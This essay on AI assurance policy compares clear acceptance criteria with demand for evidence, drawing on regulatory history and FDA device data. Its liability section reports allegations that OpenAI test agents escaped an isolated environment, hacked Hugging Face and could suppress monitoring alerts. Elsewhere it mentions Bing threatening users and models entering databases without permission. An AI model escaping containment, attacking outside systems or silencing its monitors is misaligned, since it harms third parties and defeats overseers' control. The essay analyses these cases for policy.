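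Whether AI resembles the narrow case or the wide one depends on the assurance method. The EU Code gives question sets and simulations as examples of evaluation, so a company can guess roughly how much of this the AI Office expects, and a cautious company may do extra. An internals audit is closer to the wide case, because the office might want a full audit of every model or might give audits no weight. A recall would cost a company far more than an audit, but the Commission has had the power to order recalls only since August 2026, so companies have little basis for estimating the risk. Unclear criteria may therefore increase spending on familiar tests while leaving new methods unfunded.

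Companies often ask regulators for clearer rules. Their lobbying is good evidence that uncertainty costs them money, but weak evidence that clarity would make them invest more in safety. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* offers an explanation for the lobbying that doesn't depend on safety investment. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), a firm gains nothing by passing with a wide margin, but loses more from a bad failure than from a slight one. Greater uncertainty makes both wide passes and bad failures more likely, so it lowers the firm's expected profit even if the firm hardly changes what it does. Large companies will therefore accept less favourable rules as long as those rules are clear.

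### Deciding before or after the event

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, compares the costs of settling a law's content before and after people act. Kaplow calls a law a rule if officials settle its content beforehand and a standard if they settle it afterwards. AI policy usually calls standards of this kind principles. The regulator pays once to work out what companies should do under a rule, whereas under a principle every company has to work it out for itself, and then a judge or official has to do so again.

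Rules have the advantage when the same question comes up often. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator would have to spend $10 million to establish what a sound internals audit involves, while each company could reach a workable answer for $2 million. The experts who drafted the EU Code expected its safety chapter to cover between 5 and 15 companies. With five companies, the total cost would be the same either way, but with fifteen, the companies would spend $30 million to save the regulator $10 million, which clearly favours a rule.

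Companies release models often and may face the question again each time, which favours a rule. But a regulator that studies the science of auditing this year may have to repeat the study next year, which would raise the cost of the rule above 10. Kaplow also distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A regulator can publish a crude limit in advance, or wait and then apply an elaborate test, so open criteria need not be lenient or simple.

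### Locking in a weak test

This comparison assumes that the regulator would write a good rule. Opponents of early AI standards doubt that it could, since researchers are still finding out which tests measure what they are supposed to measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study of benchmarks designed to assess whether AI systems are harmless. Many of these benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. If a regulator had adopted one of them as its criterion, a developer could have improved its score by training a more capable model, which it was going to do anyway, so the rule would have produced no investment in safety even though it was clear.

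A weak test can remain in use after regulators know enough to write a better one. Once the test is official, companies hire people and build software to run it, suppliers sell products that pass it, and inspectors learn to read its results. Replacing it would make much of that work worthless. A company with a better method would get no credit for using it until the regulator changed the rule, and would bear the disadvantage of being the first to argue for the change. The test also limits effort, as in the first row of the table, where the developer stops at exactly 10.

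American nuclear regulation partly supports this fear. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started with specific requirements for power plants and began moving towards principles only in the 1990s. By then the requirements had clearly failed to prevent serious accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979, and the industry still found them too burdensome. The officials who wrote the early rules knew more about reactors than the industry did, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start with less knowledge than the companies they regulate, so their first rules could well be worse.

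Leaving the criteria open does not prevent people from relying on weak measures, however. NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, an essay by one of the security firm's consultants, gives the example of self-driving cars in California, where developers report how often a human driver had to take over from the software. These counts became an unofficial scoreboard. The counts are weak evidence of safety, since a company can improve its count by testing on easier roads or changing its definition of a critical takeover. If a regulator states only that a car should be as safe as a careful human driver, people will tend to use whatever number is easiest to collect.

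The argument against early standards is also easy to apply too broadly. Casper and colleagues warn that industries have repeatedly used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Waiting can also make evidence harder to obtain. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that make information available. Governments can require disclosure of incidents or test results without committing anyone to a particular test, so the case against premature standards is no reason to delay such a requirement.

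### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) turns these considerations into a plan for regulating the most advanced AI. Governments would begin by requiring developers to meet broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers did so, and governments would urgently build up the regulators' expertise. As good practice emerged, regulators would replace many of the principles with rules. A few rules could apply from the start, such as one listing the information that developers must report.

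The plan claims that principles give companies a reason to invest in improving existing safety practices and inventing more efficient ones, because companies decide for themselves how to comply. It claims that rules remove this reason by requiring measures that somebody else has chosen. Schuett and colleagues infer this from the incentives and do not measure it. Their example of a company developing a safety practice is OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. No regulator had asked for that technique, and it also made chatbots much more useful, so it is weak evidence of how companies respond to principles. The technique is also meant to make a model behave well, whereas an assurance method has to show that the model behaves well.

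The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and the paper accepts that relying more on rules might be better if any of them is wrong. Two are that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are immature. Two more are that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they can judge a company's practices more easily than they could write detailed rules. The other three are that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, that their incentives differ from the public interest, and that they can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

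The last assumption is the most doubtful as a claim about investment. Schuett and colleagues support it by pointing out that the leading developers have millions of customers and are worth billions of dollars. This shows that uncertainty will not bankrupt those developers, but not that they will spend money on a method that a regulator may ignore. It also does not cover the small firms that depend on selling assurance. They also say that legal certainty can encourage companies to invest for the longer term, and they weigh this against safety and other aims.

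A staged plan also gives companies reason to expect clearer criteria. In the earlier example of the option to wait, a developer that expected an answer within about seven years did better by waiting. Under this plan, companies could not stop work altogether, because they would have to satisfy the principles in the meantime, but they could do so with cheap, familiar evidence and put off anything expensive until the rules appeared. However, the rules are meant to be based on current best practice, so a developer that expected others to copy its internals audit would have a reason to invest early. This incentive is strongest for the few companies whose practices the rest of the industry follows.

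California's "trust but verify" approach, which a state report on frontier AI policy proposed before SB 53 became law, currently applies this reasoning. In the Carnegie Endowment's study *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues defend the approach partly because companies hold much of the relevant expertise. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. They also report that, in the year after the law passed, AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The approach emphasises disclosure because a government can learn from such incidents only if companies report them.

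SB 53 adopts only part of what Schuett and colleagues proposed. They wanted regulators to have investigative powers and enough discretion to correct practices that fall short of the principles. They also suggested requiring a safety case before each new system is deployed, and even posting some officials permanently in developers' offices. California relies mainly on disclosure. A developer there can choose its own assurance methods but has less reason to expect anyone to challenge a poor choice.

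### What principles need in order to work

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) tried regulating finance through broad principles and close supervision. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), by the legal scholar Julia Black, examines the FSA's work, and one case shows the main attraction of this approach. Five traders at Citigroup used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. This disrupted several markets and forced at least one to close. No specific rule prohibited the trades, because nobody had imagined them. The FSA still fined the bank £4 million and took back almost £10 million of profit for breaching its principles on due care and on responsible organisation and risk management. AI regulators can also expect to face conduct that nobody has imagined, and detailed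 rules would give them no way to act against it.

Black sets demanding conditions for success. The regulator and firms must trust each other and work closely together. Firms must want to do more than the minimum. The regulator must explain its aims clearly and enforce them predictably. People must also not rush to litigate, which Black considers a particular difficulty for the United States. Because enforcement must be predictable, the wording can stay open only if firms can still form a fair idea of what the regulator will accept.

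Even where these conditions hold, Black finds seven paradoxes. The one that most weakens the case for open criteria concerns compliance. Principles let firms comply in new ways, but firms that do not know what an enforcer will accept may act conservatively, as if bound by detailed rules. They may also come to resemble one another. When the FSA told firms to treat their customers fairly, consultants sold them systems that differed in detail but shared the same core. This is an informed observation, since no detailed research on the results existed when Black wrote. If AI developers behave the same way, each will buy the audit its competitors have already bought and see an unfamiliar examination of model internals as an unnecessary risk.

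Several of the other paradoxes bring back the problems that principles are supposed to avoid:

- **Interpretation:** A general principle can acquire a precise meaning that outsiders do not know. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, set no minimum share of a company that the public must be able to buy, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10%.
- **Communication:** The FSA explained its principles in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff searched each new one for hints of a change.
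- **Enforcement:** A regulator that never punishes a breach of principle loses credibility, but one that punishes harshly drives firms to demand detailed rules.

Principles give compliance departments more freedom but can also overload them, because they have to decide questions that a rule would have settled. Principles can encourage an ethical culture, but they can also discourage one, because firms end up ranking their duties by the risk of being caught breaching them. The last paradox is that principles can help to build trust but need some trust from the start. AI regulators and developers have had little time to build any.

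Black recommends principles with detailed rules underneath them in some areas, because firms can exploit gaps in precise rules and a timid regulator will be timid under either system. Her later paper *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010) traces how the approach lost much of its political support in the financial crisis.

### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a more troubling response to vague law than caution. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examines how American employers reacted to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but didn't make clear what compliance involved. It also regulated employers' procedures more than their results and was weakly enforced. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies. They could visibly show compliance this way without changing whom they hired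 or promoted. In time, such structures shaped what people understood compliance to mean.

AI rules have all three of these features to some degree. Under the White House Accord, for example, companies agree to set up safety teams, board committees and internal standards, but the agreement is not legally binding. A company could do all of this at modest cost and show the results to anyone who asked. An internals audit costs more, is harder for outsiders to appreciate, and might reveal a fault that delays a release. If symbolic compliance is enough, open criteria will bring investment in departments and documents, and very little in new ways to test whether a model is safe.

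Defenders of open criteria answer that this describes vague law without supervision. According to Black, the FSA checked whether firms treated customers fairly by investigating how they designed, marketed and sold each product and what they did after the sale, and it made them show that the customer's interests came first at every stage. Officials can supervise vehicle cybersecurity in a similar way under a United Nations regulation known as R155. NCC Group explains that an official learns rather little from watching a test attack on a car, and more from how the manufacturer chose what to test, how it ranked the faults, who decided what to do about them, and how the car changed afterwards. An official could put the same questions to an AI developer about an internals audit. A company that had bought the audit for show would struggle to point to a decision that the audit had changed.

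This answer is persuasive in principle, but it only works if officials can follow the technical work and have the authority to act on what they find. NCC Group reports a significant shortage of cybersecurity skills in Britain's vehicle certification agencies, and officials would find an AI model's internals harder to judge than a car's software. Schuett and colleagues expected regulators to bring in independent experts until they had enough of their own. Under the Accord, the companies choose and pay those experts.

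## The case that demand for evidence matters more than clarity

If a developer chooses its own auditor and nobody can stop it from releasing a model, it has little reason to pay for a thorough audit, however clear the criteria are. Some people think this is the main reason companies spend too little on assurance methods. Developers don't have to satisfy anyone, so clarifying what would satisfy a regulator changes little.

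In the worked example of the option to wait, regulatory acceptance made the capacity to run internals audits worth $30 million, and building it cost $10 million. Acceptance is worth that much only if something valuable depends on it, such as permission to sell, cheaper insurance or a large contract. Otherwise, acceptance may bring just $5 million of goodwill, and the developer would not build the capacity even if the regulator had promised in writing to accept the results.

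### Why cheap audits drive out rigorous ones

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how a market can lose its best products. Sellers of used cars know which ones are bad, but buyers do not, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw their cars. In the end there may be only bad cars for sale, or none.

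Suppose a rigorous audit of an AI model costs the auditor $2 million and a superficial one costs $200,000. Customers who could tell them apart would value the first at $3 million and the second at $300,000. If they believe half of all audits are rigorous but cannot tell which, they will value any audit at $1.65 million. Rigorous auditors lose money at that price and leave the market, and customers will then pay only $300,000.

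Audits are more vulnerable to this than used cars because an auditor on a fixed fee can always do less work, while the owner of a good car cannot easily make it a bad one. The developer also picks the auditor, although customers, officials and the public rely on the report. A developer with something to hide will prefer a superficial audit, and an honest developer gets no credit for paying ten times as much for a thorough one.

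### A legal gate: the Clean Air Act

A law can create demand for evidence by forbidding a company to sell its product until an official has accepted the evidence. The best-known test of such a law concerns car exhaust. A catalytic converter makes exhaust gases react over a metal surface to form less harmful ones. The engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary one by the late 1950s, but carmakers did not install it. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the government accused them of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market, and the case ended in a settlement.

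The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) recounts that a Los Angeles County lawyer advised in the 1950s that any requirement to fit an emission-control device would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market". Carmakers could therefore avoid the requirement for as long as nobody perfected the device, which gave them a reason not to develop one. AI rules that require only state-of-the-art methods create a weaker version of this incentive.

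Congress removed the escape route in its 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, said that the law might ask industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". New cars had to emit about 90% less of three pollutants within five or six years, by any technology the manufacturer liked. Economists call this technology forcing. A manufacturer also needed a certificate from the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), based on test results, before it could sell a car. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, give the limits and the dates:

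| Pollutant | Limit (grams per mile) | Original deadline | Deadline after delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4, later relaxed to 1.0 | 1976 | 1981 |

The EPA could suspend the limits for one year if manufacturers could not meet them. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler applied for a suspension in April 1972, and the agency refused on 12 May. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit appeals court sent that decision back because the EPA had not adequately answered the manufacturers' evidence that the technology was unavailable. The EPA then set weaker interim limits for 1975, and Congress postponed the full limits in 1977.

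This procedure gave carmakers a reason to look incapable, since a company that proved it could meet the limits would have lost its case for a delay. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) analyses this kind of problem, in which a regulator cannot commit to a standard and firms consider how their innovation will affect the standard they face. Makers of emission-control devices had the opposite interest, and several testified at the hearings. Independent assurance firms could do the same if AI developers claimed that a safety test was impossible.

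Even the weaker limits put catalysts in more than 80% of new cars in the United States in 1975, up from none in the 1974 model year. The EPA later estimated that the full 90% cut had added $746 to the cost of a car, which few drivers would have paid voluntarily to clean air that everyone breathes. A crude converter had existed for more than ten years, so carmakers had mostly lacked a reason to finish developing it.

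### Whether carmakers believed the threat

Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, studied how the 1970 law brought advanced emission controls into American cars. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment. Chrysler may not have done so, because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law, according to an account of their work in *Regulator credibility*, an extract from a 2008 book on low-carbon innovation.

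The airbag shows what can happen when a deadline is easier to move. The government ordered carmakers to install automatic protection for people in the front seats by July 1973. General Motors offered airbags on some models from 1974 to 1976, sold only 10,000, and gave up. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, note that airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. They attribute the difference from the catalytic converter to politics and the regulatory process, not to cost or complexity. Apart from its one-year suspension, the EPA needed Congress to move its deadlines, whereas the road safety agency could postpone its own.

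The airbag rule also had a measurable criterion, a limit on injuries to a dummy in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles per hour. On this account, both rules were clear but only one had a credible threat behind it, so the comparison strongly supports the demand argument. However, in *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), another federal appeals court sent the airbag rule back because the agency had specified the dummy too loosely for tests to be repeatable, so an unclear criterion contributed to the delay. Lee and colleagues also object that Gerard and Lave treat both technologies as ready once carmakers had introduced them, and neglect how much work remained for carmakers and their suppliers.

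Patent counts help separate the effect of clear rules from the effect of regulatory pressure. Lee and colleagues counted 2,108 American patents on emission control and 6,357 on car safety between 1968 and 1998. Both kinds increased in the 1970s and 1990s, when regulatory pressure was rising, and declined in the 1980s. Carmakers still knew the exact emission limits in the 1980s, so clarity was not enough to keep invention from declining. Higher spending on compliance was also associated with more patents for airbags and seat belts, so pressure may encourage inventions even when a mandate fails to put them into cars. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since many inventions are never patented and many patents are worth little.

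All this evidence concerns safer products rather than new assurance methods. The Clean Air Act did not depend on a new method, because engineers could already measure the gases in exhaust and the government specified the test. Regulators would have no agreed measurement for enforcing a law that ordered a 90% cut in the chance of a model deceiving its testers. Such a law might push developers to invent one, but we cannot infer from the catalytic converter whether it would.

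### How demanding the rule is

*Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) reviewed ten environmental and safety rules of the 1970s besides the Clean Air Act, on substances including asbestos, lead and mercury. It concluded that stringency was the most important influence on innovation. Three rules led to radical innovation: those on PCBs (industrial chemicals used in electrical equipment), aerosol propellants and workers' exposure to lead. When the agency proposed each of these rules, there was substantial doubt that industry could meet it. The bans on lead and mercury in paint were also very strict, but companies switched to substitutes they already had.

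Outsiders often invented the substitutes. Monsanto, the only American maker of PCBs, left the business, while Dow Corning and General Electric developed a replacement. Firms outside the chemical industry invented a pump that made aerosol propellant unnecessary. If AI followed this pattern, a strict demand for evidence might help small assurance firms more than it helps the developers' own safety teams.

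Ashford and colleagues still give clarity some weight. They think too much uncertainty can lead companies to do nothing, while too much certainty produces only the minimum technology needed to comply. They describe their account of the ten cases as somewhat subjective, and their comparison shows the effect of stringency more clearly than the effect of uncertainty.

Strict rules do not always produce innovation. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) lists twelve conditions that make it more likely. The leading AI developers meet two of them, since they compete fiercely and have money to spare. AI regulation falls short on others, including a credible threat of enforcement and regulators who understand the industry well.

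### Liability and insurance

Courts can also create demand for evidence of safety by making a developer pay when its system causes harm. The evidence is then worth whatever it saves the developer in expected damages, and no official has to approve anything in advance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of developing advanced models without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, missed warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also says OpenAI has admitted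 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which contain no criteria for testing AI. If the case reaches judgment, a court will have to decide what "adequately" required in July 2026. The suit therefore creates demand for evidence but leaves the criteria unclear. Calfee and Craswell's analysis implies that developers may respond by doing too much or by giving up.

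The size of the threat is also uncertain. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a fiftieth of the cost of the audit capacity in the worked example. If it counted every user who read a misleading statement, the penalty could be enormous. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the practices in question.

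OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Since the attack, it has strengthened its safeguards, published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. It did so without waiting for published acceptance criteria, which fits the argument that pressure matters more than clarity. But the pressure came after the harm and from several sources at once, so the episode cannot show how much the threat of liability contributed.

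Liability can also discourage a company from looking for faults. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer might advise a developer that an audit of its model's internals could become evidence that the developer knew of a danger. The developer would have less reason to avoid the audit if courts treated a failure to look as equally blameworthy as knowing of the danger, or if the law protected companies that found faults and fixed them.

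An insurer has a clearer interest in checking for safety, because it pays for accidents. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, sold steam boiler insurance together with regular inspections. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, so the demand for inspections came almost fifty years before the profession's common criteria.

Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn which inspections worked. AI insurers have few past losses to study, and the worst accidents could cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. If a $100 billion loss would bankrupt a company, it has no greater financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion loss. Liability and insurance may therefore lead companies to fund evidence about frequent, moderate harms and neglect the catastrophes that concern regulators most.

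### Customers

Customers can refuse to buy a system unless there is evidence that it is safe. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. The interviewees expected regulation and market forces to be the main influences on whether assurance becomes an established profession. Because many governments were moving away from regulation, the paper advises assurance providers to explain how their services help clients win business. It also recommends using procurement rules to encourage demand.

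Big customers such as governments and banks can hire experts to tell a rigorous audit from a weak one, which eases Akerlof's problem, but most smaller customers cannot. Customers also care mostly about harm to themselves. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions that OpenAI was still testing, so no buyer had occasion to ask for an audit of them. Customers are likely to pay for evidence that a product is accurate, secure and lawful to use, and much less likely to pay for evidence about risks to outsiders.

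### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way to create demand without requiring the government to know which methods work. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for clients and choose their own methods. The government would check their results and could withdraw a licence.

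This would give a private company a reason to invest in assurance methods. A private regulator that spent $10 million on a way to audit model internals could spread the cost over five clients at $2 million each. It could also use the method without first persuading an official to recognise it, as long as it kept meeting the government's targets. Illinois's compulsory audits and California's rules for auditors are already parts of such a scheme, but neither state has set outcomes for auditors to achieve.

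Developers would still choose their regulator and might prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the private regulators, which requires it to measure outcomes. The government can count crashes by self-driving cars, but for the gravest risks it cannot wait for catastrophes to happen, so it would need acceptance criteria to judge whether a private regulator's evidence was good enough.

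### Demand without criteria

Creating demand alone runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a law requires every developer to buy an audit but does not specify what the audit must examine. The $200,000 audit in the lemons example then satisfies the law as well as the $2 million one, and the law mostly increases sales of the cheaper audit. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring algorithms are one test of this prediction, and the White House Accord's equally open-ended audit pledge may be another. Akerlof's argument therefore partly supports the advocates of clear criteria, because his market fails when buyers cannot recognise quality.

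The effects of demand and clarity probably depend on each other. If a method has no other use, its expected return is the chance of acceptance multiplied by the value of acceptance. A developer facing a $10 million cost would not invest if acceptance were worth $5 million, even if clearer criteria raised the chance from one half to certainty. If acceptance were worth $30 million but had only a one-in-five chance, the expected return would be $6 million, and the developer would still refuse. In that second case, either making acceptance certain or doubling its value to $60 million would change the decision. A study of a reform that changed only demand or only clarity could therefore find no effect even though both matter.

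Demand for evidence can also produce clarity. The EPA had to decide whether to suspend its emissions limits, so it assessed the technology and held hearings between 1972 and 1975. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that a legal settlement barred carmakers from sharing their emissions research at the time. The hearings helped to establish what was technically possible. An AI regulator that had to approve or refuse models would similarly have to say which evidence it believed, although its first decisions might be poor.

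### Questions that evidence can answer

The three views lead to different expectations on several points:

- When a regulator publishes criteria without changing who must produce evidence, does spending on assurance methods rise? It should if uncertainty holds companies back, but it should hardly change if they have no reason to satisfy anyone.
- When a law starts to require evidence without saying what counts, do companies develop new methods or buy the cheapest familiar one?
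- Does the first company to bring a new kind of product or evidence to a regulator wait longer than its followers, and does published guidance shorten the wait?
- When a regulator formally accepts a method, does investment in it increase, and do rival methods lose money as a result? Defenders of open criteria would expect them to.
- Do companies that know the test in advance become safer, or only better at passing it?
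- Under broad principles, do companies try unfamiliar methods or copy their competitors?
- How much do AI developers spend on methods that no regulator, insurer or customer has requested? Heavy spending would count against the claim that unclear criteria are the main obstacle, and also against the claim that weak demand is.

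## Do unclear criteria delay new products? Evidence from medical devices

Medical devices provide better evidence than AI about what happens when a regulator publishes its criteria. The FDA has regulated devices since 1976 and keeps a record of how long each high-risk device took to get approved. For many kinds of device, it published its criteria only after several products were on sale.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, generally just register their facilities. For a Class II device, such as a hearing aid, the company usually has to show through the 510(k) procedure that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, for which the company submits clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. *Regulating the Innovators*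 (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies that put the average cost of dealing with the FDA at $24 million for the 510(k) procedure and $75 million for premarket approval.

Drug companies normally run three phases of randomised trials. For devices, the regulations allow many kinds of study, if qualified experts could fairly conclude from them that the device is safe and effective. A rule that covers both pacemakers and breast implants cannot specify much about how to test either, so a company with a new kind of device often applies without knowing what evidence the agency will want.

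### What it costs to go first

*Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014) gives an extreme example. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular believed it was close to approval for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

To find out how common such delays were, Stern collected data on 847 Class III devices whose makers applied between 1977 and 2007 and won approval. The FDA had sorted them into 249 narrow categories, called product codes, such as silicone breast implants. Stern compared the first device in each code with the first one whose maker applied after the FDA had approved that pioneer. After adjusting for medical specialty, year, expedited review and the company's record of earlier approvals, Stern found that pioneers spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the approval process. The journal version,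 *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same figures. Among later devices, the order of entry made no clear difference to approval times.

New drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs from the same period, each later position in the order of entry added about 2% to approval time. A regulator has reason to hurry the first treatment of its kind, and the FDA's requirements for drug applications are specific and long established. Stern argues that the agency would like to approve the first device quickly too, but that uncertainty about how to judge it outweighs this preference.

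The delay is expensive but not ruinous. Bringing a Class III device to market cost about $94 million on average. At a discount rate of 11.5%, tying up that sum for 7.2 months costs about $6.7 million, or 7% of the total. The delay also equals 16% of the time a pioneer could expect to be alone on the market, which averaged 3.8 years across all the devices, and 21% for heart devices, which averaged 2.8 years. A rougher calculation puts the loss at 8% of the device's lifetime revenue, but it may count postponed sales as lost.

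In the internals audit example, a 7% surcharge would add $0.7 million to a $10 million investment. The pioneer's expected gain would fall from $5 million to $4.3 million, so going first would still be profitable, though less so than waiting. The pioneer in that example gave up because teaching the regulator cost $6 million, far more than Stern's estimate of the cost of delay. However, Stern's estimate leaves out legal fees and any extra trials, which can be large, as Acorn's $30 million shows.

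Companies with little money should be the most reluctant to go first. Stern classed heart-device makers as financially constrained if they were small, privately held and not part of a larger group. These companies made up between 7% and 17% of pioneers and between 14% and 23% of followers, depending on how the count treated companies that a larger one bought around the time of the application. Their share was lower among pioneers under all three definitions, but none of the three differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. This modestly supports the argument that small assurance firms suffer most from unclear criteria.

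### Unfamiliar technology or unwritten requirements

A pioneer's approval could take longer because officials do not understand the technology, which clearer criteria would not fix. Stern separated this explanation from unclear criteria by using how the FDA assigns product codes. The agency sometimes opens a new code for a modified version of a device it already knows well. For example, it approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in the 1980s. From 1997 it put some later designs into new codes, including a group with two electrodes in the heart instead of one.

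Stern sorted 183 heart devices into eight families by function, such as stents, valves and defibrillators. When Stern controlled for whether the FDA had already approved a device from the same family, being first in a product code still added 5.3 to 7.2 months, while being first in the whole family added no measurable delay.

Stern concludes that technological novelty has little to do with the delay. The evidence for this is thin because the eight families include at most eight first devices. One estimate is that being first in a family shortened approval time by 1.1 months, but the margin of error is about 11 months either way, so novelty could have added as much as ten months. There is stronger evidence that companies with familiar technology were also delayed, and something other than novelty must have caused those delays.

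Unwritten requirements are a plausible cause of delay. Drug-eluting stents are small metal tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine to stop it narrowing again. Companies first applied to sell them in 2002, but the FDA didn't publish its criteria for them until 2008, after five applications and four approvals. Stern found four FDA documents that set out criteria like these, covering nine product codes for heart devices, and compared approval times before and after each was published.

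| Device type | Guidelines published | Average approval time before (months) | Average approval time after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 |

Adjusted for order of entry, year and other differences, approval times fell by about ten months. Stern's most cautious estimate, a fall of 6.1 months (41%), came from matching the applications to others for similar heart devices that never received guidelines.

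The result supports the case for clear criteria, but only 15 applications came after the guidelines. The FDA also chose when to publish the guidelines, and did so after approving several devices of each type. Officials may have become faster through experience and written the guidelines because they had worked out what they wanted. Some slow applications may also be missing, because recent applications appear in the data only once the FDA has approved them. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 for this reason, but the guidelines came out between 2008 and 2010, so some slow applications under them could still have been pending when Stern finished the analysis. Matching applications by year and order of entry reduces both problems but cannot eliminate them in such a small sample.

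A delay is also different from a lost investment. Every device in Stern's data reached the market, so the data leave out companies that gave up halfway or never started because they could not tell what the FDA would want. Stern therefore draws no firm conclusion about how many devices went undeveloped.

The measured delay starts when a company applies, usually after it has finished its main trial. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that these trials took a median of three years for 27 devices that addressed an unmet medical need. If unclear criteria lead companies to run longer trials as a precaution, the 7.2 months understates the true delay. But the figure could also overstate the delay caused by unclear criteria, because the FDA may demand more evidence from the first device of its kind.

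### Nanomedicine after 2007

*How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?* (Kwon, Youtie and colleagues) examines an earlier stage, when inventors turn published research into patented technology. It studies nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles, often to carry drugs to particular parts of the body. In July 2007 an FDA task force concluded that the agency's existing powers were broad enough to cover such products, but warned that nanoscale materials might change a product's regulatory status or the procedure it had to follow. The FDA promised guidance and released a first draft in June 2011.

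Kwon and colleagues treat the years in between as a period of regulatory uncertainty. They counted how many US patents cited each of 41,321 papers on nano-enabled drug delivery published between 2003 and 2012. For comparison, they used 2,705 papers on synthetic biology, another young field with medical uses, where the rules did not change. If uncertainty discouraged companies from developing nanomedicine, patent citations to its papers should have fallen after 2007 relative to citations to synthetic biology papers.

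Before 2007 the two fields followed similar trends. The gap in patent citations over the seven years after publication became statistically clear for papers from 2010 and grew for later papers. The estimates imply that nanomedicine papers from 2010 received about 43% fewer patent citations than they would have if the fields had kept following similar trends. The shortfall was about 57% for 2011 papers and 59% for 2012 papers.

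The drop was clear only in papers on emerging topics, which Kwon and colleagues identified by searching titles and abstracts for new, fast-spreading terms. Other researchers continued to cite nanomedicine papers as often as before, relative to synthetic biology, so the science had not become less influential. This pattern would matter for AI because it suggests that unclear criteria do the most harm to the newest ideas.

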